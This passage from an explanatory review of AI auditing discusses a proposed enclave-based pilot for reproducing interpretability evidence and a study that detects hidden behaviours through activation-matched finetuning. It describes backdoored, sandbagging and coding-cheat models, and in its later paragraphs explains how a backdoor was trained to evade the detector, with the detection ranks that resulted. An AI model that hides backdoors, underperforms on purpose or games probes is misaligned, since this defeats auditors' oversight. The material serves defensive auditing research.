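An outside examiner would try to reproduce each result in a secure enclave, within a computing budget fixed in advance, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

Seth and Sankarapu answer several objections. One is that better behavioural tests, combined with a structured safety argument, are enough in aviation and medicine. They accept this approach for limited properties such as bias or a specific capability, but argue that the ways aircraft fail are better understood than the ways AI models fail. Another objection is that interpretability is too immature, which they give as the reason the pilot should be voluntary. Others might say that the real problem is access, but Seth and Sankarapu answer that evaluators with more access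 still mostly collect behavioural evidence. They see AI control, which means designing safeguards that hold even if the model is hostile, as complementary because it doesn't establish what the model itself is like.

They think the strongest objection is that internal evidence could be as fragile as behavioural evidence and only look more scientific. A probe may detect alarming words rather than the decision to refuse, and a company could train its model to pass the probe. They answer that it is harder to game three different methods at once than one. If the pilot can't produce reproducible results, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask companies to prove.

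The pilot accepts only claims that an examiner can check on a set of test cases, such as that the model refuses a type of request. It therefore leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is checking claims like "This model has no hidden objectives." Success would show that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, which would be useful, but not that they can prove a dangerous property is absent.

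Similarity scores would fit best in comparing a model before and after safety training. An examiner could compute CKA or Procrustes similarity at every layer, then start the probes and patching where the representations changed most. The scores would only guide the search, because any training changes the activations. The examiner could also run the same comparison on a model given an equal amount of training on harmless material. If both models changed in the same layers, the pattern would have little to do with safety.

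This comparison requires the version from before safety training, which companies may be reluctant to share. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller-scale patching are already practical in enclaves for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full patching is not yet practical above about 405 billion. The enclave test with the much larger GLM-5.1 suggests that probes could also work above 70 billion. Patching needs many more runs and remains harder.

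### Finding the prompts where two models differ

A comparison with another model can also help find hidden behaviour if the examiner keeps a separate result for each prompt instead of averaging everything into one score. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a similar public model that they assume is clean. They proceed in three steps:

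1. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Run both models on a new, broad set of prompts and measure the remaining mismatch for each one.
3. Read the prompts with the largest mismatches.

Ordinary prompts rarely trigger a hidden behaviour, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour. The two models should then differ more on prompts close to the trigger, even if nobody knows what the trigger is.

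In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The examiners scored 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. The group about Harry Potter ranked first, although its prompts didn't express an obsession and so didn't trigger the behaviour. The top of the list would have given an examiner a good clue to the behaviour.

The method also gave clear signals for seven other backdoored models, a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests, and one trained to cheat on coding tasks. It was much weaker at finding political censorship in two Chinese models. For DeepSeek-7B, none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten.

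Some of these results may overstate how well the method works. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any trigger, but the researchers added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. They warn that this matters most for the coding result. Triggers without a meaning, such as a random string of characters, have no related prompts that could reveal them.

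Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that this can't hide the behaviour without damaging it, but the damaged versions could still be a problem. In one, the behaviour appeared in 48% of the cases where it should have, and the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, so an examiner who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. In another, the behaviour appeared in 13% of those cases and the group ranked 86th. Even that rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

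All the suspect models had between seven and nine billion parameters, and none was a model that reasons at length before answering. Haselhorst and colleagues say a clean result doesn't prove a model has no hidden behaviour. They also have no formal way to separate tampering from ordinary differences between two companies' safety training, so the method is better suited to comparing versions of one model than to comparing competitors' models.

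For a closed frontier model, the natural reference would be the same company's previous version. But if both versions had the same hidden behaviour, the comparison might show no mismatch.
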